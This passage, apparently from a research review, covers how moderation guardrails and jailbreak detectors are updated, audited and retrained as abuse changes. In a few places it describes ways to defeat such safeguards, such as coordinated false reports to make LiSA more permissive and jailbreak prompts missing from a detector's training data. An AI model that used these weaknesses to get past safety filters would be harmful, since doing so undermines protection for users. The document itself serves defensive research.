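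Real reports would be harder to use. The simulation included a report of every mistake the guardrail made, but a user who gets help with something harmful has little reason to report it. The wrong labels were also unusually mild. Kim and colleagues flipped labels only on the guardrail's actual mistakes, and because there were only two possible labels, each flipped label matched the guardrail's original decision. Members who wanted to weaken the forum's guardrail would report its correct refusals as mistakes, which the simulation didn't test.

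LiSA's evidence counts can also overstate the support for a rule. LiSA credits a new rule with every report from that day that has the same correct answer, whatever its subject. If the guardrail wrongly refused five unrelated requests in one day and made no other mistakes, a new rule about slugs would start with five supporting reports and pass the threshold immediately. When LiSA merges similar rules, it adds their counts, so it can count one report twice. Double counting may explain how one of its example rules reached 170 supporting reports in a simulation with at most 500 decisions, most of them correct.

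### Patterns that outlast the memes

A stored example is most useful when new abuse resembles it, but new memes often look nothing like old ones. In *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues present RepMD, a detector that looks up how earlier harmful memes were put together. One common pattern is to present an ordinary failing, such as bad parenting, as typical of one group. The same pattern can recur with a different picture, joke and group.

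RepMD starts with harmful memes that at least three of five AI models failed to recognise. A larger model explains each failure, then works out why the meme's creator chose each element and whether a harmless one could have replaced it. RepMD links the resulting patterns in a graph and removes near-duplicates. For a new meme, it retrieves related patterns, turns them into step-by-step guidance and gives this to the model that judges the meme.

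ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro was 69.9% accurate without RepMD. Its accuracy rose to 81.1% with patterns from the same type of harm, such as racism or misogyny, and to 78.7% with patterns from only the other four types. Patterns learned from one type of harm can therefore help with another, which is useful when a new type appears and the operator has no examples of it.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether patterns go out of date, using memes they collected from Twitter in 2025. These are the results for GPT-4o on 100 memes per quarter:

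| Test memes | No patterns | Patterns from the same quarter | Patterns from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| July to September | 55% | 66% | 65% |
| October to December | 65% | 80% | 78% |

Patterns from the previous quarter worked about as well as current ones, while a fine-tuned detector lost 11 to 14 percentage points in the same comparison. However, the test sets are small, and three months is a short time for a pattern to go out of date. Jiang and colleagues did not test patterns from two or three quarters earlier.

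### A specialist for each threat

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) present RouteGuard in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. Updating it takes some training but leaves most of the system unchanged. RouteGuard has five small guardrails, each trained on one area, such as cybersecurity or physical harm. A trained router sends each conversation to one or more of them, or to none if the conversation seems safe. To cover a new threat, the operator trains a new guardrail, freezes the old ones and updates the router.

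RouteGuard, with a router of 4 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.702 across 15 types of harm. A single fine-tuned guardrail of the same size as the router scored 0.699, so splitting up the work hardly improved ordinary detection. The stronger argument for the design is how it handles updates. When Mo and colleagues added the five areas one by one, RouteGuard kept its ability to identify types of harm better than single guardrails fine-tuned on each area in turn.

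That comparison favored RouteGuard, because its router trained on a 20% sample from all the areas at every step, while the single guardrails trained only on the new area. Replaying old data might have helped them too. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that RouteGuard needs some old data. An operator that has deleted its old posts therefore couldn't update the router this way.

### When the right entry goes unused

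In all of these systems, adding something new leaves the older examples, rules or specialists in place. The system may still mishandle older harms if it fails to find the right entry, or finds it but doesn't follow it.

Sometimes a guardrail that relies on a library of examples has none relevant to the prompt. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that looks up the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones before it classifies a prompt. On prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229. (This measure averages precision over different levels of recall, and 1 is perfect.) Adding 1,691 examples to the library, some of them from the same dataset, raised this to 0.791 without retraining.

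Part of this improvement may reflect a difference in style, because the dataset's safe prompts were ordinary photo captions and its unsafe prompts came from another source. The new examples could have taught the guardrail to recognise captions. Still, the low first score shows how badly a lookup system can do when its library doesn't cover users' requests.

Systems differ in how they handle inputs without a good match. If no stored rule applies, LiSA falls back on the original guardrail. Goodtriever always uses the 1,024 nearest entries and rescales their votes to add up to 1, so distant neighbours can count as much as close ones would. Irrelevant comments could therefore affect the chatbot's next word.

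As a store grows, new entries can also crowd out old ones. LiSA gives the guardrail at most two general and two narrow rules per decision. If the forum accumulates dozens of rules about pests, the rule against poisoning pets may no longer be among the closest matches, and the guardrail would not receive it even though it is still in the store. Nobody tested this directly, and LiSA's short simulations probably produced too few rules to show it.

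How a system measures similarity also matters. On the quarterly memes, GPT-4o with RepMD averaged 69.3%. The average fell to 64.5% when Jiang and colleagues retrieved memes that looked similar instead of memes with similar patterns, and to 60.1% when they retrieved nothing.

Good retrieval isn't enough if the model doesn't follow the retrieved guidance. Jiang and colleagues found that the model departed from the guidance in 35% of RepMD's errors. Another 60% involved memes with very simple visual features, such as game characters built from cubes, which the model couldn't interpret. Only 5% involved a completely new pattern.

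RouteGuard can similarly fail by sending a conversation to the wrong specialist. With the same five specialists, its macro-F1 was 0.702 using the trained 4-billion-parameter router and 0.486 using a simpler one that copied the routes of similar past conversations. No specialist checks a conversation that the router classifies as safe. For example, if the forum's router sends 90% of fraud posts to the fraud specialist, which catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%. A later router update could reduce the share of fraud posts that reach the specialist, even if the specialist doesn't change.

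Separate storage can also prevent useful learning from spreading. Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, compared Goodtriever with DExperts as they added languages one at a time. The order mattered less for Goodtriever, whose toxicity scores differed by an average of 0.03 between two orders, compared with 0.10 for DExperts. But DExperts benefited more from varied data. When every language had translations of the same comments, DExperts reduced toxicity in Arabic, Hindi and Korean by 12%, compared with 31% for Goodtriever. When the translated comments differed between languages, DExperts' reduction rose to 43%. Fine-tuning allowed training in one language to reduce toxicity in others, which Goodtriever's separate entries could not do because they did not share information.

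### Rules that conflict or expire

A store can hold entries that contradict each other. LiSA's narrow rules do so deliberately, because they describe two sides of a boundary. The guardrail receives both rules with their evidence counts and must decide which one applies. This worked well in the simulation, but it depends on a model interpreting them correctly.

A change in the definition of harm is harder to handle, because the forum has to find every post it affects. If the forum decides to allow teasing about technique, Goodtriever lets it simply move the clown posts from the toxic store to the non-toxic one, which takes effect as soon as the forum has rebuilt the search index. Any affected posts it misses will keep steering the chatbot away from language that is now permitted.

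LiSA could take a long time to drop an old rule by itself, because its evidence never expires. By the formula above, the example rule with 170 supporting reports and two contradictions would need more than 100 further contradictions to fall below the threshold. A moderator could delete the rule, but LiSA rebuilds its rules from saved drafts at each update, so the moderator would have to delete the drafts as well.

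In RouteGuard, a revised rule about insults would require retraining the specialist that handles them. The other specialists could stay as they are if the revision doesn't move posts from one area to another. These points are inferred from the designs, not measured, because none of the studies of Goodtriever, LiSA, RouteGuard or RepMD changed an existing definition of harm during a test.

### Speed, cost, deletion and false reports

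| System | What an update requires | Main cost | How to remove something | Protection against false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodtriever | New comments and a rebuilt index | 77% more time to generate text | Delete the comment's entries | None beyond the original labelling |
| Class-RAG | New labelled examples | A lookup and longer input for each prompt | Delete the example | None beyond the original labelling |
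| LiSA | New rules from reported mistakes | About 2,700 tokens per report | Delete the rule and its drafts | Evidence threshold for general rules |
| RouteGuard | A new specialist and an updated router | Training, plus a sample of old data | Retire or retrain a specialist and update the router | People settle disputed training labels |
| RepMD | Analysis of memes that models misjudged | Several calls to a large model | Delete the pattern and anything merged with it | None beyond the original labelling |

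The clearest advantage of a store is that it can be updated quickly. Chen and colleagues estimate that a change to their library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes several days to weeks. Neither estimate includes the time needed to notice the new abuse.

These methods save on training but add computation to every use. Goodtriever took 0.0189 seconds to write 20 tokens, compared with 0.0107 for GPT-2 Large alone. DExperts took 0.0334 seconds because it runs three models. LiSA does most of its extra work outside live traffic. Writing rules takes an average of 427 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens per reported mistake, which is little per decision if the guardrail reuses each rule many times. Using a much smaller model to write the rules saves money, but it lowered LiSA's final score from 0.962 to 0.915.

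Deleting an entry from Goodtriever's stores removes all of that entry's effect, which is an advantage over fine-tuning when a member asks the forum to erase a post. Class-RAG offers this only for examples added later, because its developers fine-tuned the classifier with the original library. LiSA's rules can still contain names, although rules seem safer for privacy than stored posts. LiSA instructs the model that writes general rules to leave out names, but the software builds narrow rules directly from the reported cases. One published example names Ben, who attended a public lecture, and the two people who were worried about him. They are characters in a test scenario, but on a real forum they could be members.

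Only LiSA has a mechanism for handling false reports, and five coordinated members might be enough to defeat it. The forum could require a moderator to approve any rule that makes the guardrail more permissive, and let stricter rules take effect at once. A false report could then cause needless refusals for a while, but it couldn't on its own make the guardrail allow harmful requests. LiSA already allows separate thresholds for permissive and restrictive rules, although Kim and colleagues did not show that changing them reliably controls the two kinds of error.

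A store can also serve as a temporary fix until the next full retraining. The forum could add the first fraud posts to its store on the day they appear and include them in the training data later. After retraining, it would need to test the filter with those entries switched off before deleting them.

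## How much fresh data does adaptation need, and how often?

Someone has to find examples of the new abuse before an operator can add entries to a store or retrain a filter. Finding them can take a moderator weeks, while the computing often takes much less time. Omrani and colleagues took about six hours to adapt one model to 58 more kinds of abuse and test it on them, or roughly six minutes per kind.

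### Thirty examples of a rare harm

Suppose one post in 1,000 on the gardening forum offers a fake cure. A moderator who reads posts at random needs about 30,000 of them, on average, to find 30 examples, and nearly 40,000 to be 95% sure of finding that many. At ten seconds each, reading 30,000 posts takes 83 hours.

A rough fraud detector could shorten this. If its precision is 10%, the moderator finds 30 examples among about 300 flagged posts, which take 50 minutes to read. But the detector only finds the kinds of fraud it already recognises. Suppose it catches only the 40% of fake cures that mention a price. The forum would have to run it over 75,000 posts to collect 30 examples. All 30 would mention a price, so training on them might do little for the other 60%. The moderator still needs to read some posts at random, even though 3,000 random posts would contain only about three fake cures.

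Advertising has the same problem. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who work on ad moderation at Google, list scarce data, unbalanced classes and the high cost of human labelling among their main difficulties. They study ads that are offensive only when paired with a particular search query, so reviewers have to find harmful combinations of ad and query instead of single ads.

### Choosing which posts people label

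Active learning reduces how much people have to read by using a classifier to select what they label next. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a simple version for sorting attacks on language models into categories. People label a few random prompts, a small classifier trains on them, and people then label whichever prompt is closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Each category needed 100 to 200 labels. Random sampling sometimes found too few examples of the rarest categories to start with, so the researchers searched for prompts similar to a text they had chosen. Such a search favours what people already know about, as the forum's fraud detector did.

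Another option is to cluster similar items and use the clusters to decide what to label. In *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024), this raised one classifier's F1 by 2.7 points to 64.3, and adding variations written by a language model gave the best results. Data selected using one model also helped other models.

Google's ad safety team reports a much larger saving. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with a few hundred from experts. Their process works like this:

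1. A language model reads a definition, of clickbait for example, and labels a large collection of ads.
2. Software clusters the ads labelled clickbait, and separately clusters those labelled harmless.
3. Where two clusters overlap, the software picks pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Experts label those pairs.
5. Some of the expert labels train the model and the rest test it. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

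Krause and Chang measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two moderators each flag a random 10% of posts, they agree on 82% of posts by chance. Two moderators who each flag 10% and agree on 90% therefore have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

| Model size and task | Kappa after 100,000 crowd labels | Kappa after expert labels | Experts' agreement with each other |
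|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Training used about 400 expert-labelled examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, and testing used another 250 and 150. The larger model improved a lot but the smaller one hardly improved, so better labels don't help every model. Even the best result was well below the level of agreement among the experts.

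It's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right ads. The comparison also changed who labelled them and raised the share of harmful examples from about 5% to 40%, and no test used expert labels on randomly chosen ads. The test ads were selected the same way as the expert-labelled training ads, which probably favoured the models trained on those ads. Label quality seems to matter a lot. The crowd's labels had a kappa of only 0.59 with the experts' on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, and Krause and Chang say labels need a kappa above 0.8 to reliably beat crowdsourced data.

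Krause and Chang give revised policies and new kinds of unsafe ads as reasons to retrain, but they don't report testing either. The process could also miss a new kind of unsafe ad, because the experts never see one if the first model labels every example harmless and no flagged ads resemble it.

### What a handful of examples can teach

In 2021, Meta tried to reduce its need for labelled examples with Few-Shot Learner. According to Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content*, collecting and labelling the thousands or millions of examples for a new classifier typically took several months, while the new system could adapt within weeks. It could work from a policy description alone, from a description with fewer than 50 examples, or after further training on a small set of examples.

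Meta tested the system on posts that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination and posts that came close to inciting violence, such as "Does that guy need all of his teeth?", but gave no accuracy figures. It credited the system with helping to reduce hate speech, but only in combination with its other classifiers and changes to the News Feed. The first mode resembles later policy-reading classifiers.

The 58 extra tasks from Omrani and colleagues give a better idea of what a few examples can do. These tasks include new targets of abuse, such as refugees and disabled people, and new sources, such as chat dialogues and the Stormfront forum. After training on the original sequence of 26 tasks, each model received 16 labelled examples of a new task. The average AUC scores were:

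| Earlier training on abuse | Adapters | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.786 |
| 26 tasks in sequence, no protection | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| 26 tasks in sequence, weight consolidation | – | 0.766 |
| 26 tasks in sequence, regularised generator | – | 0.819 |
| 26 tasks together | 0.816 | 0.796 |

Adapters with no earlier training on abuse scored 0.806, so most of the performance came from the 16 examples and the underlying language model. The regularised generator scored only 0.013 higher. Unprotected sequential training made both designs worse at learning new harms, although the adapters did much better after the random task order.

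Omrani and colleagues repeated the test with 8 and 32 examples. Every model improved with more examples, and their ranking stayed the same, except that the regularised generator overtook the unprotected one as the number grew. An operator with fewer than ten examples therefore can't count on the regularised generator to do better.

These tests also start with examples that have already been collected. One of the 58 tasks is to recognise calls for violence on Gab, where 24 of 5,510 test posts contained one. At that rate, someone would have to read about 3,700 random posts to find 16 that call for violence.

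An operator can use the first few examples for a quick fix and retrain later. *FARM* (2026) describes this approach for malware, where new malware families correspond to new harms. The system adapts to a new family from a few samples, then retrains on all the old and new data once it has at least 100. Retraining raised the average F1 on new families from 0.85 to 0.94. The threshold of 100 came from experiments on malware, so it's only a rough guide for abuse. If the forum receives 5,000 posts a day and its operator finds every fake cure among them, the operator will have 16 examples after about three days and 100 after 20 days.

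A store may not need many more than that, since Goodtriever's smallest toxic store held the equivalent of about 500 short comments.

### Writing the missing examples

Another way to avoid searching for rare posts is to generate them. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for harmful images. One model reads the safety policy and proposes a borderline scene, such as live puppies on sale in what looks like a vending machine, and an image generator produces it. The classifier being improved then judges the image, and so do three separate runs of another model, which serve as raters.

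The system keeps an image as a hard example if the raters disagree with each other or all disagree with the classifier. When the raters are split, they see each other's arguments and vote again, and three runs of a stronger model settle any remaining splits. In one run of the system, 392 proposals produced 45 hard examples, or about one in nine. In the forum's fraud example, a random search for real posts succeeds one time in 1,000.

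The classifier's weights stayed the same. For each test image, it received the four most similar stored examples, along with the written policy. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash on HoliSafe, a public collection of images:

| Guidance | False negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0.220 |
| Written policy | 41.3% | 0.731 |
| Policy and 4 of 350 ordinary synthetic examples | 29.7% | 0.815 |
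| Policy and 4 of 50 hard synthetic examples | 24.5% | 0.849 |

The policy made the biggest difference, and 50 hard examples helped more than 350 ordinary ones. Showing the classifier more examples at a time did not help. In a test with an older model, the false negative rate stayed at about 72% whether the prompt contained one example or 16.

But the test set was unusual. It consisted of 918 images that an older Gemini model had misjudged without a policy, and 872 of them were unsafe. With so few safe images, any classifier that flagged many images would have high precision. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 17 of the 46 safe images with the policy alone and about 20 with the hard examples. These images were difficult, so it should wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary safe images.

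The benefit also depended on the models and the policy. Hard examples reduced the false negative rate from 72.8% to 51.5% for Gemma 4, an open model, but only from 72.6% to 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hard examples produced by an older set of models barely helped Gemini 3 Flash. On more than 3,000 real ads, under a policy that Google had refined repeatedly, hard examples cut the false negative rate by a further 2.8 points, while ordinary examples raised it slightly. Synthetic examples may therefore be most useful soon after an operator writes a policy, before people have worked through its difficult cases.

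Models also labeled the synthetic images. If those models make the same error in applying the policy, they can all assign the same wrong label, which the classifier can then learn. Developers can instead expand real failures that people have confirmed into a training set, as in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026).

### Ten months of jailbreaks without new labels

The easiest data to get is ordinary, unlabelled traffic. Piet and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak detector could stay current through self-labelling, or retraining on its own predictions. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

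The detector was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. When Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month and never updated it, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They compared this with two ways of retraining every week. In one, the detector received the correct label for every prompt from the past week, as if people had checked them all. In the other, the previous week's detector supplied the labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period at two false positive rates:

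| Training | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, self-labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the fixed detector would miss 42 out of 1,000 jailbreaks, and either retrained detector would miss three. If the prompts were spread evenly over the period, the first month contained about 2,300, so self-labelling avoided about 21,000 further human labels. When Piet and colleagues looked at the final month alone, monthly and weekly retraining both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks.

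Each round used all the data collected so far, a form of joint training, so the detector had little chance to forget old jailbreaks.

The way Piet and colleagues built the dataset may have made self-labelling easier. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation based on a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten from a pool of 76 texts, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and combined each with a different harmful request. The same text therefore appears about 40 times on average. Once the detector has labelled a few copies correctly, retraining helps it recognise the rest. Piet and colleagues also assume that users do not reword a text after a detector blocks it, though real users may.

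Jailbreaks also made up about one prompt in six, a far larger share than most harms make up on a live site. With that mix, if a detector catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, about one in 200 of its flags is wrong. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, half of its flags would be wrong, and the detector would then train on those wrong labels. An operator could reduce this problem by having people check only the flagged prompts, which would still be a small share of traffic.

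### When a detector teaches itself mistakes

Self-labelling worked less well when the first detector was weaker. Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment with one week of initial human labels instead of a month:

| Training after the first week | 1% false positives | 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Weekly, self-labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
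| Monthly, self-labels | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Every two months, self-labels | 96.3% | 95.5% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-labelling did worse than no retraining at all, and worse still when retraining was less frequent. At 0.3%, weekly self-labelling helped, but self-labelling every two months made no difference. These are single runs, and the fixed detector in the main experiment had a margin of error of two points, so small differences from that detector may be due to chance. Human labels had a clearer advantage, keeping the share caught at 99.6% or higher even with retraining only every two months.

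A smaller model, TinyLlama, also benefited more from human labels than from self-labels. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 93.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 94.6% after retraining on self-labels and 99.7% after retraining on human labels.

Piet and colleagues tried to reduce computation by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about. The share caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when they used the most uncertain half, and to 96.8% when they used the most uncertain tenth. Both are below the fixed detector's 98.0%. A detector that labels its own most uncertain items trains mainly on the labels most likely to be wrong. Active learning also selects uncertain items, but it sends them to people who can correct the labels.

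The same problem explains why drift has to be slow. Suppose insults on the forum change from "clown" to "turnip clown" and then to "turnip". The filter labels "turnip clown" harmful because it contains a familiar word, and retraining then teaches it to associate "turnip" with insults too. If members switch straight to "turnip", the filter labels those posts harmless, and retraining reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were missing from its training data. Of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

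Some systems detect unfamiliar inputs and learn from them. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small guardrail to measure how far each prompt is from the safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. A prompt that is far from both triggers an update to a small set of additional weights. The guardrail needed a median of two update steps to reach its best detection of a new type of attack, though the slowest case took 38. A version of Llama Guard needed a median of four. After all the updates, the AdaptiveGuard model still had a median F1 of 85% on ordinary prompts.

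In that test, the unfamiliar prompts used for training were attacks, but on a live site many would be harmless. The forum's first post in Welsh, for example, would also be far from everything in the training data, so a moderator should check unfamiliar posts before the filter learns from them.

Self-labelling fails completely when the rule is revised, no matter how slowly people's language changes, because the filter keeps producing labels under the old rule. The forum then needs new labels from people, or a classifier that can take the new rule as input.

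Relabelling stored cases also works without retraining. *Case as Judge* tested this on 50,000 posts, including 10,000 whose labels changed with the policy. But the model that represents each post had first been trained on 100,000 labelled examples, so updating without retraining still depended on a large initial set of labelled data.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the errors that build up without it. A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose a newly retrained filter misses r more posts each week than it did the week before, and retraining costs as much as C missed posts. If the forum retrains every T weeks, its average weekly cost is

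C / T + rT / 2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C / r). With C = 50 and r = 4, the forum should retrain every five weeks. If drift became four times as fast, the best interval would be half as long. The formula assumes steady decline, so it would not have suited the German newspaper's filter.

An alternative is to retrain when an alarm detects falling performance. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by two kinds of alarm in 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other when the error rate differed significantly between older and newer items. Every policy had a limited number of retrainings, and each new model took effect only after a delay.

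In tests on artificial data where the model stayed fixed between retrainings, models retrained on a schedule were more accurate under sudden and gradual drift than models retrained when either alarm went off, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points. Retraining on an alarm did better only when the data kept switching between two states.

The threshold alarm wasted most of its retrainings on random variation before the drift began. In the artificial data, the model normally got 23.8% of items wrong, and the alarm went off when the error rate over the last 200 items exceeded 27%. Chance alone would push a given set of 200 items past that threshold more than one time in ten. The other alarm often missed gradual drift. On a set of financial transactions, it also used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 test settings. Fraud made up 3.5% of those transactions, and many kinds of abuse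 are rarer than that.

Delays can also make a system skip scheduled retrainings. Suppose the schedule calls for a new model every 500 items, but training and deploying one takes as long as 520 items take to arrive. The system can't start a second retraining while the first is under way, so it skips every other one.

Dasari also tested models that updated a little after every item, and for those, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. But updating this way requires the correct label for every item immediately, which a moderation team doesn't have. Both alarms also depend on knowing the error rate, so the forum would have to keep labelling a sample of posts just to run them.

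These experiments used a simple linear model on artificial data, network traffic and loan records, so the exact differences may not carry over to abuse. But they suggest that a regular schedule is a sensible default when labels are scarce. A revised rule is an exception, because the forum knows in advance when it will take effect and can prepare new labels before then.

### Which data covers which change

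| Data | Amount | Result | Change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human labels** | | | |
| Krause and Chang | About 250 or 400 expert labels for training | Better than 100,000 crowd labels for the larger model only | None tested |
| Omrani and colleagues | 16 examples per task | Average AUC up to 0.819 after the original task order | New harms, platforms and definitions, mixed together |
| *FARM* | At least 100 samples per new family | F1 up from 0.85 to 0.94 | New kinds of malware |
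| Piet and colleagues | Every prompt, every week | 99.7% caught at 0.1% false positives | New jailbreaks under an unchanged rule |
| *Case as Judge* | New labels on stored cases, after training on 100,000 posts | Updates without retraining | Revised rule |
| **Synthetic examples** | | | |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 hard examples with model-made labels | False negative rate down from 41.3% to 24.5% | None over time; difficult cases under a fixed policy |
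| **Unlabelled traffic** | | | |
| Piet and colleagues | One month of human labels, then none | 99.7% caught at 0.1% false positives | Gradual change under an unchanged rule |
| Yang and colleagues | Prompts flagged as unfamiliar | Best detection after a median of two update steps | New forms of attack under an unchanged rule |

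## How do operators notice a stale guardrail and repair it?

A guardrail's logs record what it flagged and what it let through, but not which of those decisions were wrong. Operators learn about mistakes from user reports, appeals, audits of random traffic, and scores that measure how unfamiliar new content is.

### Reports, appeals and audits

User reports are a cheap way to find harmful content the guardrail let through, but they are a biased measure of harm. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures harm. They note that many harms go under-reported, that some users don't report content they were looking for, and that rare harms produce too few reports to track. On Pinterest, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with the amount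 of violating content users see.

Appeals help operators find the opposite error, where a filter blocks harmless posts. If the gardening forum's filter blocks a harmless post about slugs, the member who wrote it may complain or may just leave. Appeals don't help operators find harmful posts that the filter missed, because members appeal only when their own posts are blocked.

An audit of random traffic avoids these biases. People label a random sample of posts, including ones that nobody reported, and compare their labels with the filter's decisions. This gives both error rates, but it takes a lot of labels.

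### What an audit costs

Suppose the forum wants to know whether its filter's false negative rate has risen from 2% to 4% since spring. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. In each period it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled harmful posts, where p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.04. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

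Only harmful posts count towards this number. If 10% of posts are harmful, moderators have to read about 11,400 random posts in each period, which takes 32 hours at ten seconds each. If 1% are harmful, they have to read 114,000, which takes 317 hours. If a harm appears in one post in 1,000, they would need 1.14 million posts, which is more than seven months of traffic for a forum with 5,000 posts a day.

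Large failures can be detected with much smaller samples. When half of the forum's insults switched to "turnip", the false negative rate rose from 20% to 60%. By the same formula, about 20 harmful posts from each period would be enough to detect that rise. A small regular audit can therefore catch a sudden failure but may miss a slow decline for months.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has run daily audits for over a year. A language model does most of the labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The sampling favours content that is likely to break the rules: each item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. To correct for this, Pinterest divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. If the forum were ten times as likely to sample posts with suspicious links, each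 of those posts would count a tenth as much.

With the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. By comparing weekly averages, Pinterest can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Prevalence can rise because the filter has become worse or because users are posting more abuse. To tell these apart, staff also need to know how much harm the filter is catching. If the harm it catches and the harm it misses both double, its false negative rate hasn't changed.

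Another operator, a short-video platform, has replaced its manual search for emerging problems with AI agents, one for each type of issue. According to *When Rules Fall Short* (2026), the platform judges the agents with A/B tests of the moderation models that result from their discoveries. These tests show whether a discovery was useful, but they can't show how many problems the agents missed.

### Scoring unfamiliar content

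A novelty score measures how far new content is from the training data, so it needs no new labels. Sangfor, a Chinese company that sells a guardrail for language models, uses the average distance to the ten closest training examples. It sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training examples' own scores, so about 1% of familiar traffic would exceed the threshold. On a forum that receives 5,000 posts a day, that would be about 50 posts.

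To avoid reviewing every unusual conversation, Sangfor groups similar unfamiliar ones and sends a group to staff only when it contains at least 30 conversations. The staff decide whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. Once the guardrail has learned a new harm, Sangfor adds the examples to the training data so that similar content no longer scores as unfamiliar.

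Sangfor's August 2026 paper *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes the score as part of SESG, a system for updating the guardrail. The paper doesn't report how many threats the score found. In practice, operators learn of missing categories of harm mainly from customers.

### One round of repair

Gambling is a good example of how SESG works, because the guardrail had never learned to treat betting advice as harmful:

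1. A customer, such as a bank, notices that the guardrail is letting through requests for betting advice. Sangfor's staff confirm the failure, collect at least 30 examples and describe the boundary. A text counts if it promotes or assists gambling, but not if it only mentions it. This takes about two hours, and the next steps are automatic.
2. Three language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, in Chinese and English. The harmless ones stay close to the subject, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal payments, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block the whole topic.
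3. SESG checks the labels against the staff's description, and the current guardrail judges every example eight times. SESG keeps all the hard examples, meaning those the guardrail got wrong at least once or judged with an average confidence of 80% or less. It also keeps some easy ones, favouring whichever label the guardrail already handles better. For gambling, this left 2,740 examples.
4. SESG trains a new guardrail from the original base model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on these examples and everything it kept from earlier rounds.
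5. It releases the new version only if F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data. In other cases it tries an extra stage of training that penalises missed harm more heavily than over-blocking. If a second attempt at generating data also fails, people take over.

A round took 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. These figures exclude the time before anyone notices the problem. From April to June 2026, Sangfor needed to add 15 threats, and SESG handled 14 of them. The staff had previously handled three or four a month.

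Sangfor built the system and measured its performance, so these results need independent confirmation. It has published its test sets for six of the threats, so others can test their own guardrails on them.

### One score across seven versions

The table shows F1, from 0 to 100, for gambling and for the first threat that SESG added, harmful requests written in classical Chinese.

| Version | Threat added | Gambling | Classical Chinese |
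|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 52.4 | 72.7 |
| 1 | Classical Chinese | 58.1 | 96.7 |
| 2 | False territorial claims | 55.5 | 96.1 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 60.0 | 95.6 |
| 4 | Gambling | 98.6 | 95.2 |
| 5 | Role-play | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| 6 | Mathematical notation | 98.2 | 96.2 |

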